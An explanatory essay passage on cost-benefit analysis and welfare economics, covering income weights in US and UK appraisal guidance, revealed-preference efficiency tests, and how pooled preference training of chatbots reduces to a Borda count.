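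At the new price, what she owns is worth 200 dollars. Her old satisfaction was 100 × 25, or 2,500. She could reach that level with 50 baskets and 50 sacks, which would cost 100 dollars, so she would pay up to 100 dollars for the transfer. The farmer has lost grain worth 75 dollars. Adding her gain and his loss gives a net gain of 25 dollars, although the transfer has produced nothing. To compensate him, she would have to return all 75 sacks, which would put both of them back where they began. The 100 dollars depends on her being able to sell 50 baskets at a dollar each, but she has no buyers. The same calculation would also give a gain of 25 dollars for moving the sacks back.

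Both problems arise because prices change, and a road across one marsh would hardly affect prices. Schmid points out that Boadway and Neil Bruce, in their textbook, limit cost-benefit analysis to projects too small to affect prices and treat all households as identical. He calls this a make-believe world. The first assumption is reasonable for the town, but the second leaves out differences in income.

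### What a dollar is worth to whom

Suppose a household's utility is the natural logarithm of its income, y, and saving the marsh adds 0.01 to it. Its WTP satisfies

ln(y − WTP) + 0.01 = ln(y), so WTP = y × (1 − exp(−0.01))

Each household would pay just under 1 per cent of its income for the marsh. A household with an income of 20,000 dollars would pay 199 dollars and one with 100,000 would pay 995, although the marsh does both the same amount of good.

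Adler's example is a machine whose smoke turns the sunset red. Rich people enjoy the view from far away and would pay a lot for it. Poor people live beside the machine and breathe the smoke, but they need money so badly that they would accept a moderate sum to put up with it. Because the rich would pay more than the poor would accept, the machine passes the test even if it does much more harm than good.

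In work with Eric Posner, Adler nonetheless defends cost-benefit analysis as a procedure, not as a definition of what is right. Officials are bad at judging overall well-being directly, and may have other aims. A money total is easier to calculate and check, and it is a fair guide to well-being when a dollar does about as much for the losers as for the winners. The defence fails when a dollar does much more for one group than for the other, as in the sunset case.

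Analysts can correct for income by multiplying each household's amount by a weight:

w = (y / M)^(−ε)

M is the median income, and ε measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If ε is 0, every dollar counts the same. If ε is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility, a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the income, and the 199 and 995 dollars above count equally.

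Weighting can reverse the consultants' conclusion about the road. Suppose the 600 households that would each pay 100 dollars for the marsh have the median income of 50,000 dollars, and the 400 that would each pay 200 dollars for the road have incomes of 100,000 dollars. With ε at 1, the marsh's total stays at 60,000 dollars and the road's falls from 80,000 to 40,000. The marsh has the larger total whenever ε is above about 0.42.

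Many economists would leave redistribution to taxes. The council could build the road, charge each household that supports it 170 dollars and pay each of the other households about 113. Everyone would then be better off than if the council had kept the marsh. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) social welfare function is not society's social welfare function* warns that income weights could be very wasteful when applied to property losses. For example, with ε at 1.4, a household on half the median income has a weight of 2.6. An analyst using that weight would approve spending 2,500 dollars of a median household's taxes to prevent 1,000 dollars of damage to the poorer household's property, even though the poorer household would rather have the 2,500 dollars in cash.

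The same article warns that weights could lead to unequal protection from the risk of death. If WTP for safety falls more slowly than the weights rise as income declines, the government would value saving a poor person's life above saving a rich person's. An agency that uses one value of a statistical life for everybody has in effect already weighted for income, so adding weights would correct for income twice.

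In reply to the general argument for leaving redistribution to taxes, Schmid says that no government can move money between people without some waste. Taxes discourage work, for instance, so redistributing through projects is not always more wasteful. The argument for taxes is strong when the council will pay the compensation, but the council may build the road and never pay. The choice is then between keeping the marsh and building the road without compensation, and the weights are relevant to that choice.

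### What governments tell their analysts

In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance to US agencies on analysing regulations. In its published explanation, the office noted that every total uses weights, because adding up dollars gives each dollar the same weight whoever receives it. The revised circular allowed income weights but did not require them. An agency could make the weighted figure its main estimate, but it also had to report the ordinary total and apply the same weights to costs and benefits. The circular used the formula above, with ε set at 1.4.

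An executive order published in the Federal Register (2025) directed the office to revoke that guidance, the 2023 circular, and reinstate the 2003 version. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* dates the change to February 2025. A companion circular on federal programmes, A-94, had adopted the same weights. In April 2025 the office's director, Vought (2025), revoked it too and restored the 1992 text in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) still defends weighting, arguing that weights count everyone's welfare equally because a weighted dollar represents the same amount of welfare for everyone.

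The British government has moved the other way. In February 2026 HM Treasury, the finance ministry, issued *The Green Book 2026*, a shorter edition of its guide to appraising public spending. According to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, the new edition more strongly encourages departments to examine who gains and loses, and to use weights where relevant. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026* reports that the guide treats value for money as a balanced judgement that no single headline figure can settle. Departments are still working out how to apply weights. In May 2026 the Department for Transport published *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal*, which considers how benefits pass from one market into another. If a faster road raises rents, for example, landlords may end up with much of what commuters gain, and the analyst would have to base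 the weights on the landlords' incomes instead.

The weights also depend on the choice of ε. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses a value of 1.0 when comparing present and future benefits, but cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. If analysts used the same range for income weights, a household with half the median income would have a weight between 2 and 2.8.

### Judging without a sum

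Economists can draw some conclusions about a group without adding up individual amounts. An allocation, or division of goods among people, is Pareto efficient if no other division of the same goods would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. In *Empirical welfare economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2025) ask what purchase records can show about efficiency when people's utility functions are unknown.

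Suppose the angler once bought 3 baskets of fish and 1 sack of grain when fish cost 2 dollars a basket and grain cost 1 dollar a sack. She spent 7 dollars, and could have had 1 basket and 3 sacks for 5. The farmer, who in this example does eat fish, bought 1 basket and 3 sacks when the prices were reversed, and he too passed up the angler's combination at 5 dollars. If the council now gives her 1 basket and 3 sacks and gives him 3 baskets and 1 sack, the allocation is inefficient, because both would gain from swapping, whatever their exact utilities.

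The general method extends each person's revealed preferences using three assumptions: more is better, preferences are transitive, and a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as a third bundle if both of them are. By the main theorem, an allocation is efficient under some utility functions that fit the data if and only if no other division of the goods beats it on these extended comparisons. The swapped allocation in the example meets this condition, so the purchases can't rule out that it is efficient.

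The conclusions are often weak, because a few purchases leave most bundles unranked. Chambers and Echenique also show that two allocations can each be efficient under some utilities that fit the data, even though no single set of utilities makes both efficient. They give a sufficient condition for a proposed change to fail Kaldor's test under some preferences that fit people's purchases. If the condition holds, an analyst can't claim that the purchases justify the change. If it doesn't hold, the change may still fail, because the condition isn't necessary.

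The method can't rank one efficient allocation above another, and giving everything to the farmer may be efficient. It also applies only to goods that people buy and consume separately, so it can't be used to decide what to do about herons that the whole town shares.

### One model trained on many people's choices

Developers who train a chatbot on people's comparisons of its responses face the same problem. They usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one set of scores with the Bradley-Terry model, as if one person had made them all, with slight randomness in their choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people disagree, these scores rank the responses by Borda count, if the data are unlimited and every pair is compared equally often. Borda count is a voting rule that ranks each option by the share of people who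 prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20 per cent gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 3.2 points, but training will teach the chatbot to leave it out, because four users in five prefer that.

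More data would not help. If the low-income students gained only 2 points each, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4, but every comparison would have the same result. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. Standard training does recover it in some cases, such as when people differ only by random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example is not such a case, because mentioning the grant matters far more to one group than to the other.

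The pooled scores therefore go wrong in a different way from the consultants' totals. A household's dollar amount reflects both how much it cares and how much money it has. A comparison counts the same whoever makes it, but doesn't show how much that person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving little weight to extreme preferences can also be a safeguard, since a chatbot that catered to the people with the strongest feelings could be dangerous.

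How a Borda count ranks two answers can also depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose 60 users rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A. If the developers compare only A and B, A wins with 60 per cent. If they include C, A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and C every time, for an average of 70 per cent. B now scores higher than A, although no user's ranking of A and B has changed and every user ranks C below B.

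In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet four conditions at once. The conditions are that the rule always produces a complete and transitive ranking, ranks one option above another if everyone does, ranks any two options without regard to how people rank the rest, and does not simply copy one person's ranking.

Users may also gain by lying. If the 60 who like A best pretend to rank B last, B's average falls to 40 per cent, C's rises to 50, and A wins with 60. A single user among thousands could hardly change the result, but an organised group might.

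Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of one score. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that people disagree or are judging by different standards. They tested this on comparisons in which some people had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm, the standard model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 per cent of the time. One version of their model, which ranked answers by a score near the bottom of each range, did so 13 per cent of the time and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. Without this cautious rule, the same version scored the harmful answer higher 32 per cent of the time, so the improvement came from the rule and not from estimating a range.

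The cautious rule might also protect the low-income students, but it could give any small group with strong objections something close to a veto. Developers would have to decide which minorities deserve that protection, and the range of scores doesn't help them decide.

Later proposals change the rule for combining preferences. In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues suggested looking for a chatbot whose answers people prefer, on average, to those of any rival. In the three-answer example this selects A, which beats both of the others, and removing C would not change the result. In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed learning a separate reward function for each group and maximising the score of the worst-off group. If each group gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last, this selects B, the only answer that neither group ranks last. The method assumes that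 a point means the same to both groups, the kind of comparison that Kaldor and Hicks had tried to avoid.
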